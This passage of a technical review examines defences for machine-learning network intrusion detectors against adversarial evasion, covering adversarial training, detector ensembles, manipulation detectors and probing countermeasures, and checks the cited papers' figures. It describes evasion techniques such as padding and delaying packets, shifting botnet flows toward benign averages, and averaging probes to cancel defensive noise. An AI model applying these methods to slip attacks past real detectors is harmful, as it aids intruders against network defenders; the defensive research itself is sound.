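Dyrmishi and colleagues gave both botnet attacks, FENCE and projected gradient descent, the same distance limit, and projected gradient descent changed every feature the attacker was allowed to change. All of FENCE's records therefore lay inside the region from which the unrealistic examples came. Because the experiment satisfied the containment condition by design, it could not show what happens when real manipulations are larger than those in training.

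Both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, and FENCE left most other features unchanged. A model that learned not to rely on that feature would resist both attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain their results mainly with two measurements. Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two attacks move the same example. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Relative distance, or "aggressiveness" in their terms, is how far an attack moves an example, divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class.

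| Task | Cosine similarity | Relative distance, unrealistic | Relative distance, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 |

These measurements fit the failure of hardening on malware, where AIMED moved examples in a different direction and more than 2,000 times as far. They do not explain why hardening worked better for botnet traffic than for text. The text attacks were about as similar in direction as the botnet attacks and closer in distance, but hardening gave only partial protection. On Neris and Virut, hardening protected completely even though FENCE moved records about four times as far as projected gradient descent did. The shared limit and the shared feature explain the difference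 more convincingly.

The 100% results also need qualification because the Rbot and Virut models already resisted most attacks before hardening. Bostani and colleagues warn against judging robustness without such a baseline. The Rbot model was also a poor detector. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious example above a random benign one, was only 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it would not show whether a hardened model caught more attacks simply by raising more alarms.

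The results count against the objection about capacity, at least for these models. Training on impossible records lowered the Virut model's ROC AUC from 80.0% to 78.8%, while training on FENCE records lowered it to 71.9%. The researchers stopped projected gradient descent as soon as a record evaded the model, which kept the changes to each record small and may explain the difference.

The botnet experiment's main limitation is that it manipulated feature records, not packets. It shows only that training on unconstrained edits of these records can protect against constrained ones.

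### Gradient-sign training against changed packets

In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) studied whether the fast gradient sign method is suitable for hardening a detector against attacks on real traffic. They collected normal and denial-of-service traffic in a controlled testbed and applied two attacks, one that edited the extracted features and one that changed the traffic before extraction. They conclude that hardening with feature-space changes is "questionable", and that the problem is worse when the attacker changes the traffic itself.

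This test is closer to a real deployment than the FENCE test, though it covers only one kind of attack traffic. Its result is consistent with Han and colleagues' result on Kitsune, where training on feature-space targets did little to stop an attack that altered packets. Neither study shows that training fails with every kind of example that takes little compute to generate. The gradient sign method takes a single step, so it explores much less of B(t) than projected gradient descent.

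### Current practice

Researchers still often train and test in feature space alone. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) presents LARAR, a method that trains a small neural network on records edited by projected gradient descent. LARAR measures how much each layer's output shifts when an attack edits the input, and adds a loss term meant to reduce the shift in the most sensitive layers. The table gives accuracy on UNSW-NB15. In the transfer attack, the edited records come from a different model.

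| Model | No attack | Gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Earlier adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

LARAR improves on the earlier method by about four percentage points, but the model still misclassifies 57% to 69% of edited records. Both training and testing limited edits to 0.3 standard deviations. Even if every real manipulation fell within that limit, these results would offer little assurance of protection.

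The explanation for the improvement is also doubtful. The weights on the two layers started at 1 and ended near −19, and a negative weight rewards a larger shift instead of penalising it. The measured shifts still fell during training, so other parts of the loss probably caused the decrease.

Limiting the change to each feature can still produce impossible traffic, although Nasir and colleagues say it keeps the traffic valid. In the earlier example, each feature of the impossible record changed by no more than 0.3 standard deviations. Nasir and colleagues tested no manipulated packets, and they leave new adaptive attacks to future work.

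Other recent studies are more cautious about such tests. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that unconstrained edits can produce records that no real flow could generate. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treats successful edits as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as evidence that an attacker could send the traffic. The same caution should apply to defences tested only on edited records.

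### When cheap examples are enough

Training on easily generated examples is most likely to work when they change the same features in the same directions as real manipulations do, and when their limits are wide enough to include the records those manipulations produce, including side effects. The model must also be able to learn from such a wide set without raising many more false alarms. Flow records may be a relatively favourable case because they have few, densely filled features. Bostani and colleagues found that adversarial training works better with such features, provided the model and the attacks suit each other.

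Before training, a defender can check the limits by running attacks with padding, delays, injected packets and different tool settings in a test network, extracting the records, and measuring how far each feature moves. If many records fall outside the planned limits, or differ in features that the generator holds fixed, the defender should widen the limits or use realizable examples.

The next step is to train three versions of the detector: one without manipulated examples, one with examples that are quick to generate but need not be realizable, and one with the same number of realizable examples. The defender sets all three to the same false-positive rate on benign traffic, then runs new attacks against each, using working traffic from a generator that played no part in the training. The quick examples are good enough if the second version catches about as many of these attacks as the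 third. If it catches fewer, the defender can repeat the test with more quick examples. The comparison is practical because it needs far fewer realizable flows than full training does. At its average speed, PANTS could generate 5,000 in about 50 minutes.

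## Combining detectors that use different models and features

A detector trained on manipulated traffic can still miss variants that its generator never produced. A second detector could catch them if it misses different ones. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), a survey, recommends combining diverse model architectures, arguing that their errors are independent, so one manipulated sample does not affect them all alike. Experiments only partly support this, because detectors with quite different architectures often fail on the same flows.

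### Voting rules and shared failures

A group of detectors that decide together is called an ensemble. Under majority voting, the ensemble raises an alarm when more than half of its members do. Under an any-alarm rule, one member is enough. Suppose manipulated attacks get past each of three detectors with probability p, independently. They defeat a majority vote by fooling at least two members and an any-alarm rule only by fooling all three, so the evasion rates are

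majority: 3p²(1 − p) + p³

any-alarm: p³

The table uses p = 40% and shows how much depends on independence.

| How the failures are related | Evasion of majority vote | Evasion of any-alarm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| Half shared: 20% of attacks fool all three, other failures independent | 32.5% | 21.3% |
| Identical | 40% | 40% |
| Each successful attack fools exactly two | 60% | 0% |

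In the last row, the third detector always detects the attack, but the other two outvote it. Majority voting also makes detection worse when the individual detectors are weak. If each detector independently misses 60% of attacks, the majority vote misses 64.8%.

The combined detectors therefore need to differ in which manipulations evade them. Using different architectures is one way to seek this diversity, but does not guarantee it.

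The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of the three members has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the any-alarm rule raises the rate to about 3.0%, while majority voting lowers it to about 0.03%. If all three raise the same false alarms, the rate stays at 1% under both rules. To keep an any-alarm ensemble at 1% with independent errors, the operator would have to lower each member's false-positive rate to about 0.33%, and each would then miss more attacks.

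### Why manipulations transfer

A manipulation designed to fool one model transfers if it also fools another. Models trained on the same features and flows tend to learn similar rules. If the botnet flows in the training data have short gaps between packets, a decision tree and a neural network will probably both associate short gaps with botnets, so lengthening the gaps will lower both models' botnet scores.

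Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, describe how Aiken and Scott-Hayward altered the packet rate, payload size and two-way traffic of a flooding attack. Detection accuracy fell from 100% to as low as 0%. A random forest, a logistic regression and a support vector machine lost similar amounts of accuracy, although they work in very different ways. A model that compares each flow with its nearest neighbours lost the least accuracy.

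### Three neural networks with an any-alarm rule

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, tested three defences on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained a plain neural network, a convolutional network, and a convolutional network followed by recurrent layers, which process their input as a sequence. All three networks used the same 65 flow features and reached F1 scores of about 0.96.

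They then ran five attacks on 50,000 malicious flow records. The attacks used only one kind of feedback, whether each attempt raised an alarm, but they needed it hundreds or thousands of times, and real attackers rarely get that much. The attacks could change 22 features by up to 20% each, as long as related values stayed consistent. For example, a mean had to stay between the corresponding minimum and maximum. The paper calls these features time-based, but six of them describe packet counts, byte counts and window sizes. One of the six, the number of forward packets in a subflow, changed most, by 11.5% on average.

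The attacks succeeded in up to 35.7% of attempts against a single model, and in about 27% on average. Zhang and colleagues first defended against them by combining the three models in an ensemble that passes a flow only if all three classify it as benign. This any-alarm rule, which they call voting, lowered the average success rate to about 11%.

The average hides large differences between types of traffic. The table shows the success rate of one attack, Pointwise, which changes as few features as possible.

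| Malicious traffic | Plain network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 40.2% | 0.7% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Slow web flooding | 99.0% | 0.0% | 53.2% | 0.0% |
| SSH password guessing | 0.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration | 56.1% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| Distributed flooding (HOIC tool) | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% |

For the first three types, at least one model resisted almost every manipulation, and the ensemble did as well as that model. A majority vote could have let through up to about 40% of the manipulated botnet flows, because two of the three models were vulnerable. For infiltration and HOIC flooding, the models were equally vulnerable and combining them barely helped.

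The Pointwise attack fooled the ensemble in 13.9% of attempts. If the three models had failed independently, it would have fooled all of them in about 2.8%. The difference is partly because the attack ran a new search for changes that would fool the whole ensemble, but the models also missed many of the same attacks before any manipulation. Each model missed just under 5% of unmodified attacks, and so did the ensemble. If those misses had been independent, the ensemble would have missed about 0.01%.

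Manipulated flows transferred unevenly between the models. Of those that fooled the plain network, 22% also fooled the convolutional one, while 70% of those that fooled the convolutional network also fooled the plain one. In a second version of the task, where the models had to name the type of attack, about 90% of the flows that fooled the recurrent network also fooled each of the others.

### Retraining and query detection

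The second defence was ensemble adversarial training, where "ensemble" refers to the source of the examples, not to a vote. Zhang and colleagues attacked all three models with three gradient-based methods and collected about 3.45 million successful examples from 250,000 malicious flows. They added these, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrained each model. The attacks could change any feature by up to 20%, and the resulting examples did not have to correspond to valid traffic.

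Retraining lowered the average success rate by 5.8 percentage points in the binary task and 6.7 points in the task with named attack types. The paper's text gives these figures as the rates after retraining, but its charts show that they are the sizes of the drops. The average in the binary task was still about 17% after retraining.

Retraining helped the three models more than it helped the ensemble. Against four of the five attacks, it improved the ensemble by less than one point, and the fifth attack's success rate rose by about 7 points. Of the manipulated flows that had evaded the ensemble before retraining, 82% still evaded it afterward. Adding adversarial training to an ensemble therefore doesn't necessarily fix the failures that its members share.

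It also raised more false alarms. The ensemble's precision fell from 0.964 to 0.943. If the test set has the same mix of traffic as the full dataset, this implies that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.7% to 1.1%. A single model had started at about 0.6%, so the any-alarm rule itself had added few false alarms. This was because the models mostly raised the same ones.

The third defence, query detection, looks for the probing that such attacks require. An attacker who adjusts a flow step by step sends many nearly identical flows. The defence works as follows:

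1. A neural network reduces each flow to three numbers, chosen so that similar flows lie close together.
2. The system keeps up to 500 recent flows from each IP address.
3. For each new flow, it calculates the average distance to the 200 most similar flows from that address.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, the system treats the flows as probing and can block the address.

It caught four of the attacks at their 201st query, as soon as there were enough flows to compare, and the fifth by the 208th. It raised no false alarms on a stream simulated from the training data. This test is limited because a harmless program that polls a server every minute also sends hundreds of similar flows.

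With all three defences in place, one attack never succeeded and the other four succeeded in about 6% of attempts. Most of the flows that still evaded detection were infiltration traffic, and most of those needed only one query, which means the models had missed them before any manipulation. On CIC-IDS2017, the success rate was 0% for every type except infiltration. For these attacks, the results support the paper's conclusion that the defences bring detection close to 100% for most types of malicious traffic.

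Zhang and colleagues had removed three timing features that attackers might affect. Restoring one of them, the total time between the server's packets, raised the detection of infiltration above 97%. But attackers can influence that feature too. In Verkerken and colleagues' password-guessing experiment, putting several guesses in one connection increased that total time roughly fivefold.

Padding each packet of the example flow by 50 bytes raises its forward bytes by 50%, well above the 20% limit used in the tests. The attacks also edited records rather than packets, so none of the results show how the defences handle altered packets.

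### An ensemble with adversarial training

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compared defences on a larger scale, with eight attacks, fifteen models and 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several public datasets into one format. Alatawi generated all the manipulated records on one substitute neural network, then tested whether they fooled the other models. The attacks altered records in feature space, and the paper presents the results as a measure of model sensitivity, not of what an attacker could send.

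To rank the models, Alatawi defines a Robustness Index:

RI = (BA + F1 − ASR + 1) / 3

BA is balanced accuracy, the share of each class that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the classes. F1 is the F1 score, also averaged over the classes, and ASR is the attack success rate. BA and F1 are measured on a test set that includes manipulated records. The index runs from 0 to 1, but a moderate value does not necessarily mean that a detector is useful. A detector that raised an alarm for every flow in the binary test would have a BA of 0.5, an F1 of about 0.23 and an ASR of 0, for an index of about 0.58. The undefended models averaged only 0.68.

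Alatawi's proposed system, AR-NIDS, has two stages. An adversarially trained ensemble labels each record as normal, attack or adversarial, and a second model then identifies which of the eight attacks produced each adversarial record. The table shows the effects of combining models and of adversarial training separately.

| Configuration | Average attack success rate | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|
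| Fifteen models, no defence | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Ensembles without adversarial training | 0.52–0.60 | 0.74 |
| Single models with adversarial training | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Best single model with adversarial training | at most about 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The abstract reports that the rate fell from 0.41 to 0.03, but the body of the paper gives the starting rate as 0.56. Only 0.56 is consistent with the index of 0.68, because the undefended models averaged 0.79 for balanced accuracy and 0.80 for F1, and (0.79 + 0.80 − 0.56 + 1) / 3 is 0.68.

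Combining models gave little protection on its own. The plain ensembles used nine of the models that were most accurate on ordinary traffic, including the substitute. Of the three combination methods, majority voting had the highest success rate, 0.60. Projected gradient descent attacks succeeded 98% of the time against the plain ensembles. Even without adversarial training, LightGBM, a single boosted-tree model, scored higher on the index than the plain ensembles did on average.

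Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. The final ensemble combines many copies of LightGBM, which Alatawi chose because it did best after adversarial training. The fair comparison is therefore with one adversarially trained LightGBM model. The 0.15 in the table is an upper limit on that model's success rate, inferred from its index of 0.95, since neither BA nor F1 can exceed 1. Combining models therefore lowered the success rate by at most about 0.12, out of a total fall of 0.53. The result is also weak evidence about diversity between architectures, since the final ensemble used only one.

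The test favoured adversarial training, because the same eight attacks and the same substitute produced both the training and test examples. The second-stage model named the correct attack 97% of the time, which suggests that each attack leaves a recognisable pattern in the records. The ensemble may have learned these patterns, and an attacker who pads or delays real packets may not reproduce them.

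### Ensembles that were weaker than their members

In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) found that combining models could make evasion easier. They attacked single models and ensembles on CIC-IDS2017 by editing features. Two attacks that need only the detector's verdicts succeeded at least 96% of the time against an ensemble of tree-based models and against one that mixed trees with neural networks.

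A third attack, which estimates gradients from repeated queries, gave more varied results.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.74% |
| Random forest | 13.69% |
| Boosted trees | 21.96% |
| Ensemble of tree models | 50.85% |
| Four single neural networks | 2.32–3.32% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 39.20% |

The tree ensemble was harder to evade than the decision tree but much easier to evade than the random forest alone. The ensemble of neural networks was more than ten times as easy to evade as any of its four networks alone. The neural network ensemble did help against some other attacks. One gradient-based method that changes a few influential features succeeded at least 95% of the time against each network and 59% of the time against the ensemble.

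A study that compares an ensemble only with its weakest member, or with the average of its members, can report a gain even when the best single model would have been a better defense. These attacks queried the ensembles directly, and attackers who design their manipulations to evade a whole ensemble are an even harder test.

### Giving each detector different features

If detectors fail together because they use the same features, the obvious remedy is to give them different ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the features into non-overlapping groups, train one model on each group, and have the models vote on the label. Changing one feature can then affect at most one vote. Ignoring ties, an attacker must change more than g/2 votes to overturn a label that leads by g votes, so changing g/2 or fewer features cannot overturn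 it. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on images, weather data and house prices, where counting changed features is a more natural way to measure an attack than it is for network traffic.

Suppose nine detectors each read one feature of the example flow: the eight in the original table plus the backward byte rate. If all nine detect the attack, the lead is nine votes and the verdict is safe against changes to any four features. Padding the client's packets changes exactly four features: forward bytes, mean forward packet size, total byte rate and the backward-to-forward ratio. Delaying the packets also changes four, namely mean forward gap, duration and both byte rates. An attacker who does both changes seven features and can overturn the verdict. The guarantee therefore doesn't measure the attacker's effort, which depends on the packets and time needed rather than the number of features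 changed.

Han and colleagues evaded Kitsune too, even though each of its small neural networks uses a separate group of features.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) presents RESSAP, a method that chooses feature sets deliberately but lets them overlap. A feature scores higher if an existing model relies on it more and if adding small random noise to it affects the model's accuracy less. RESSAP trains classifiers on sets of top-ranked features, adds noise to their training data, and picks about a third of the classifiers at random for each decision. The table shows the success rate of an attack that searches for the smallest change that evades detection.

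| Version | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full ensemble | 96.5% | 32.49% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.63% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.80% |

Feature selection contributed the most, about 19 percentage points, while the random choice of classifiers contributed about 3. But the experiment used 600 synthetic samples with ten features each and no network traffic. A feature's tolerance of noise is also a poor measure of how much an attacker can change it, because a feature that tolerates small random errors may still be easy to change by a large amount through padding. The feature sets are drawn from the top of a ranking, so the highest-ranked features appear in many of them, and changing one of those features can affect many classifiers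 at once.

For traffic, it would make more sense to group features by what an attacker has to do to change them. One detector could use forward packet sizes, another forward timing, a third the server's replies, and a fourth the pattern of connections between machines. Rates and ratios combine several of these, so the defender would have to leave them out or accept some overlap. An attacker who pads and delays packets could fool the size and timing detectors, but under an any-alarm rule the other two could still catch the attack. If the attacker also runs the server, only the connection detector may still catch it. None of these studies tested such a split, and each detector would have fewer features for recognising attacks.

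Before deploying an ensemble, a defender can measure how often its detectors miss the same attacks. The defender replays manipulated attacks, each confirmed to still work, in a test network and records which detectors miss each one, with thresholds set so that the ensemble and the best single detector have the same false-positive rate. If the other detectors all miss nearly every attack that the best one misses, raising an alert whenever any detector does will add little protection.

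## Flagging manipulated traffic and probing

Feature selection, adversarial training and ensembles are all meant to help an intrusion detector classify traffic correctly after an attacker has changed it. A defender can instead add an adversarial-example detector, which tries to recognise manipulated inputs however the intrusion detector classifies them. Researchers have based such detectors on a record's position relative to known traffic, contradictions between its features, and its resemblance to manipulated examples in the training data.

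### Position relative to known traffic

*MANDA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has a separate test for each of two expected signs of manipulated traffic. First, the traffic must still work as an attack, so its record should stay close to the records of similar attacks even when the model classifies it as benign. Second, an attacker who changes as little as possible will stop just past the decision boundary, where the model's classification switches from malicious to benign.

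The manifold test compares the detector's verdict with the record's surroundings. (A manifold is, roughly, the region of feature space that one class of traffic occupies.)

1. A separate model spreads labels from known records to their neighbours, so records in the same cluster tend to get the same label. For a new record it outputs a pair of probabilities p, one for "malicious" and one for "benign".
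2. The intrusion detector outputs its own pair, q.
3. The test calculates ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖, where ‖p‖ is the length of p as a vector. The score is zero when the two pairs are equal and grows as they diverge.
4. The test flags the record if the score exceeds a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of the scores of unmanipulated records.

Suppose the neighbours point to an attack, with p = (0.9, 0.1), but the detector rates benign as more likely, with q = (0.2, 0.8). The score is 0.91 + 0.82 − 1.42 = 0.31. If the detector had also rated an attack as more likely, with q = (0.85, 0.15), the score would be about 0.001.

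The boundary test makes many copies of the record, adds small random noise to each, and runs the detector on them. Its score is the average length of the output vectors minus the length of their average. If every copy gets the same output, the score is zero. If half the copies come out as (1, 0) and half as (0, 1), the score is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, a sign that the record lies near the boundary.

The full system feeds both scores into a logistic regression, which needs manipulated examples for training. The manifold test on its own does not.

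Wang and colleagues tested MANDA on NSL-KDD, a revised version of KDD'99, with a small neural network that separated denial-of-service records from normal ones. They used full knowledge of the network to run three attacks, which could change each numerical feature by up to 5% of its range and lowered the network's accuracy from 91% to between 43% and 64%. They then mixed the successfully manipulated records with an equal number of unmanipulated ones, which included both ordinary attacks and benign traffic. The table shows the share of manipulated records that each method caught while wrongly flagging 5% of the unmanipulated ones. Artifact is an earlier method developed for images.

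| Method | Gradient sign | Repeated gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner (smallest change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold test | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Boundary test | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| Full MANDA | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Artifact | 12.6% | 14.8% | 28.1% |

The paper's abstract reports a 98.41% detection rate for MANDA, but the manifold test alone achieved that figure. Adding the boundary test slightly lowered detection against all three attacks. The boundary test was more useful on CIC-IDS2017, where the detector also had to name the type of attack. To catch 95% of manipulated flows there, the manifold test wrongly flagged 3.8% to 9.4% of unmanipulated flows, and the full system wrongly flagged 2.5% to 7.0%.

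Wang and colleagues test MANDA with attacks that edit feature values and send no packets, although they call these problem-space attacks. Their rules hold categorical features fixed and keep correlated features consistent, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a record can still become invalid. The results therefore do not show how MANDA handles perturbations that an attacker could produce in real traffic.

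The 2021 conference version by Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about MANDA. The later version added an adaptive attack that pushes records further past the boundary, until the network classifies them as benign with high confidence. As that confidence rose, the boundary test's AUC (here the chance that a manipulated record scores higher than an unmanipulated one) fell from 0.93 to 0.90. The manifold test's AUC stayed near 0.97, but the attack targeted only the boundary test. To defeat the manifold test, an attacker would have to move the record towards the benign cluster.

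Wang and colleagues argue that a record which moves that far would no longer be an attack. This is doubtful for flow records, which summarise sizes and timing but not content. In Verkerken and colleagues' experiment, changing one setting of a password-guessing tool made its flows last about five times as long, and the tool kept guessing passwords. Nobody has run MANDA on that traffic, but the experiment shows that flows with the same malicious purpose can lie in different regions of feature space.

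### Contradictions between features

A simpler check looks for numbers that cannot all describe the same flow. Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, defined eight such checks for flows from UNSW-NB15:

- Two fields that both record the flow's total bytes must agree, as must the matching pairs for forward and backward bytes. This makes three checks.
- The variance of the packet lengths must equal the square of their standard deviation.
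- The mean packet length must lie between the minimum and the maximum, both for the whole flow and for forward packets. The same applies to backward packets if there are any.
- If there are no backward packets, 13 features that depend on them must be zero.

Each check allows a small margin for rounding, and all 4,937 original denial-of-service records passed every check. The researchers then edited the records with two feature-space attacks, which could change timing features, volume features or both by up to 10% of their range. The table covers the 4,788 records that the detector had caught before the edits.

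| Edited features | Attack | Attack success rate | Successful evasions that failed a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gradient sign | 61.5% | 2.0% |
| Timing | Projected gradient descent | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Volume | Gradient sign | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| Volume | Projected gradient descent | 81.4% | 99.97% |
| Both | Gradient sign | 60.8% | 98.5% |
| Both | Projected gradient descent | 80.8% | 99.8% |

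The checks caught nearly every successful edit that changed volume features. They missed many timing edits because only the last check covers timing, and it applies only to flows without backward packets. A rule that the mean gap must lie between the shortest and the longest could catch some of the missed edits.

Espindola and colleagues also changed the timing and lengths of actual packets and extracted the records again. All of these records passed, as expected, because the extraction software calculates all the features from the same packets. The manipulated example flow would also pass, because 5,500 bytes over 2.9 seconds is 1,897 bytes per second.

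Consistency checks therefore catch impossible records but not manipulated traffic that someone has really sent. They can also miss feature-space attacks if the attacker recalculates the dependent features, as Zaro did with little loss of success. The attacks in Espindola and colleagues' study were not designed to satisfy the checks.

The checks can still expose tampering between the extraction software and the model, although few attackers have the access needed for such tampering. Researchers can also use the checks to remove impossible records from their own tests, since a record that fails did not come from a working extractor. Some unrealizable records may still pass.

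### A model trained on known manipulations

A defender can also train a second model to distinguish manipulated records from ordinary ones. *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (Debicha, 2023) proposes such a model as a defence against Adv-Bot, an attack from the same thesis.

Adv-Bot assumes an attacker who controls an infected machine and the server it reports to, and so can influence traffic in both directions. The attacker trains a substitute detector on traffic seen from the infected machine, without ever querying the defender's detector. The attacker then shifts the duration, packet count and byte counts of malicious flows towards benign averages until the substitute classifies them as benign. The method recalculates dependent values, such as bytes per second, after each change.

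Debicha's defence uses three small neural networks. One takes as input the features an attacker can change directly, another the features that depend on those, and the third features the attacker cannot change. Each network estimates the probability that a record is manipulated, and the defence takes a weighted average, giving more weight to the networks that did better in training. For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 with weights of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.70 give a combined probability of 0.73. Records that the defence flags as manipulated never reach the intrusion detector.

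The tests used three botnets from CTU-13 and a combined set of two from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On average, the defence flagged 93.4% of manipulated flows. The networks that used changeable and dependent features scored above 96% on precision and recall, while the one that used unchangeable features reached about 70%. The lower score is unsurprising because a manipulated flow has the same unchangeable features as the malicious flow it came from.

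Debicha also reports that the intrusion detector's detection rate rose from 24.8% without the defence to 96.9% with it. The second figure seems to cover only the traffic that passed the defence, so the two rates are not directly comparable. It cannot be the share of all manipulated flows that the two systems stopped between them, because the defence alone flagged 95% of one set of Neris flows, while the reported rate with the defence for that set is 93%.

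A larger problem is that the same algorithm produced the training and test manipulations. The experiments also edited flow records and sent no packets, although *Adv-Bot* (2023), the journal article on this work, presents the attack as realistic. Its assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are more plausible than most. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the largest change to a packet count was 0.498. The largest changes to byte counts ranged from about 116 to 1,126 bytes, and they were not whole numbers either (one was 348.368). The defence's precision and recall on that dataset were close to 100%, but it may have learned to recognise values that no traffic could produce, since real flows contain whole packets and bytes.

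None of the attacks in the thesis were designed to evade the defence itself. Debicha compared the defence with a simpler method that trains one model with manipulated examples and another without, then flags any record on which they disagree. The simpler method caught 92.6% of the manipulated flows, so dividing the features among three networks raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

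### Misleading an attacker who probes

These checks judge one record at a time, while query detection looks for the series of similar flows that a probing attacker sends. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, propose making the system's responses to the probes misleading instead. Their method, Adaptive Feature Poisoning, adds noise to features before the detector classifies them:

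1. The system records normal values of traffic features and of signals that an outsider might observe or infer, such as response time and processor use.
2. It watches those signals for a sudden change, which it treats as a sign of probing.
3. After a change, it measures how far each traffic feature has moved from its normal value. Call this distance δ.
4. It adds a random number between −ε and ε to each feature, where ε = ε₀ + αδ. The constant ε₀ sets the minimum noise, and α sets how strongly the noise grows with the deviation.

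For example, the detector might receive a packet size of 603 bytes instead of 600. The more an attacker varies a feature, the noisier that feature becomes, and the harder it should be to learn where the decision boundary lies.

Ennaji and colleagues tested this on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset with a random forest and three attacks. One probes the system quietly, one transfers manipulations from a substitute model, and one searches for the decision boundary. The table shows both accuracy over all flows and recall, which is the share of malicious flows caught.

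| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Boundary search | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

The paper presents the higher accuracy as evidence of robustness, but the defended detector missed more attacks in all three tests. Accuracy rose because most flows are benign and the detector raised fewer false alarms. Of the 1,314,720 flows in the test set, 143,849 were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 89.06% accurate. The paper reports the same accuracy for silent probing with the defence. Without the defence, the transfer attack mainly caused false alarms, and the detector still caught 95% of malicious flows.

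Ennaji and colleagues report much better results, 99.25% accuracy and 97% recall, for a version that adds noise only when it suspects probing. But this version changed only 100 of the 1.3 million flows, and the undefended detector had the same accuracy and recall on ordinary traffic. The result shows that a defence which rarely acts does little harm, but not that it stops an attack.

The study also doesn't measure how much the attacker learned. A direct test would let the attacker probe systems with and without the noise, then compare how often the resulting manipulations evade each one. Ennaji and colleagues report no tests with altered packets or with an attacker who knows about the noise. Such an attacker could repeat a probe and average the responses, since random errors with a mean of zero tend to cancel out.

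### Choosing a defence by the inferred attack

AMDS, which Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, present as an "attack-aware" system, tries to infer what kind of manipulation it faces and adjusts its response. It uses six models, ranging from a decision tree to a neural network, and combines three measurements, each scaled to between 0 and 1:

suspicion = αH + βD + γA

H is the uncertainty of the combined prediction, D is the disagreement among the six models, and A is the record's distance from average benign traffic, adjusted for how features vary together. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

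1. If the models are confident and mostly agree, the system accepts their verdict without calculating the suspicion score.
2. Otherwise, it uses A to guess the kind of attack. A high value suggests a broad shift in the features, and a low value suggests a gradient-based attack.
3. It calculates the suspicion score with weights learned for that kind of attack. Disagreement counts most for gradient-based attacks, and uncertainty for broad shifts.
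4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the record and gives more say to the models that were most accurate against that kind of attack.

The last step weights each model by the cube of its accuracy, so a model with 90% accuracy gets about 3.4 times the weight of one with 60%. If the weights were proportional to accuracy, it would get 1.5 times the weight.

Olukola and Rahimi tested seven attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. AMDS averaged 84.8% accuracy across them, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary vote of the six models. The gain came from the two attacks that shifted features broadly, with accuracy rising from 54.5% to 83.8% against "injection" and from 49.1% to 55.2% against "morphing". Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on average against the five gradient-based attacks, and from 98.3% to 96.3% on unmanipulated traffic. On UNSW-NB15, AMDS brought no improvement at the same attack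 strength.

None of these attacks had to stay within the limits of real traffic. The injection attack, despite its name, adds random noise to every feature instead of adding packets, and morphing raises every feature by 5% of its standard deviation.

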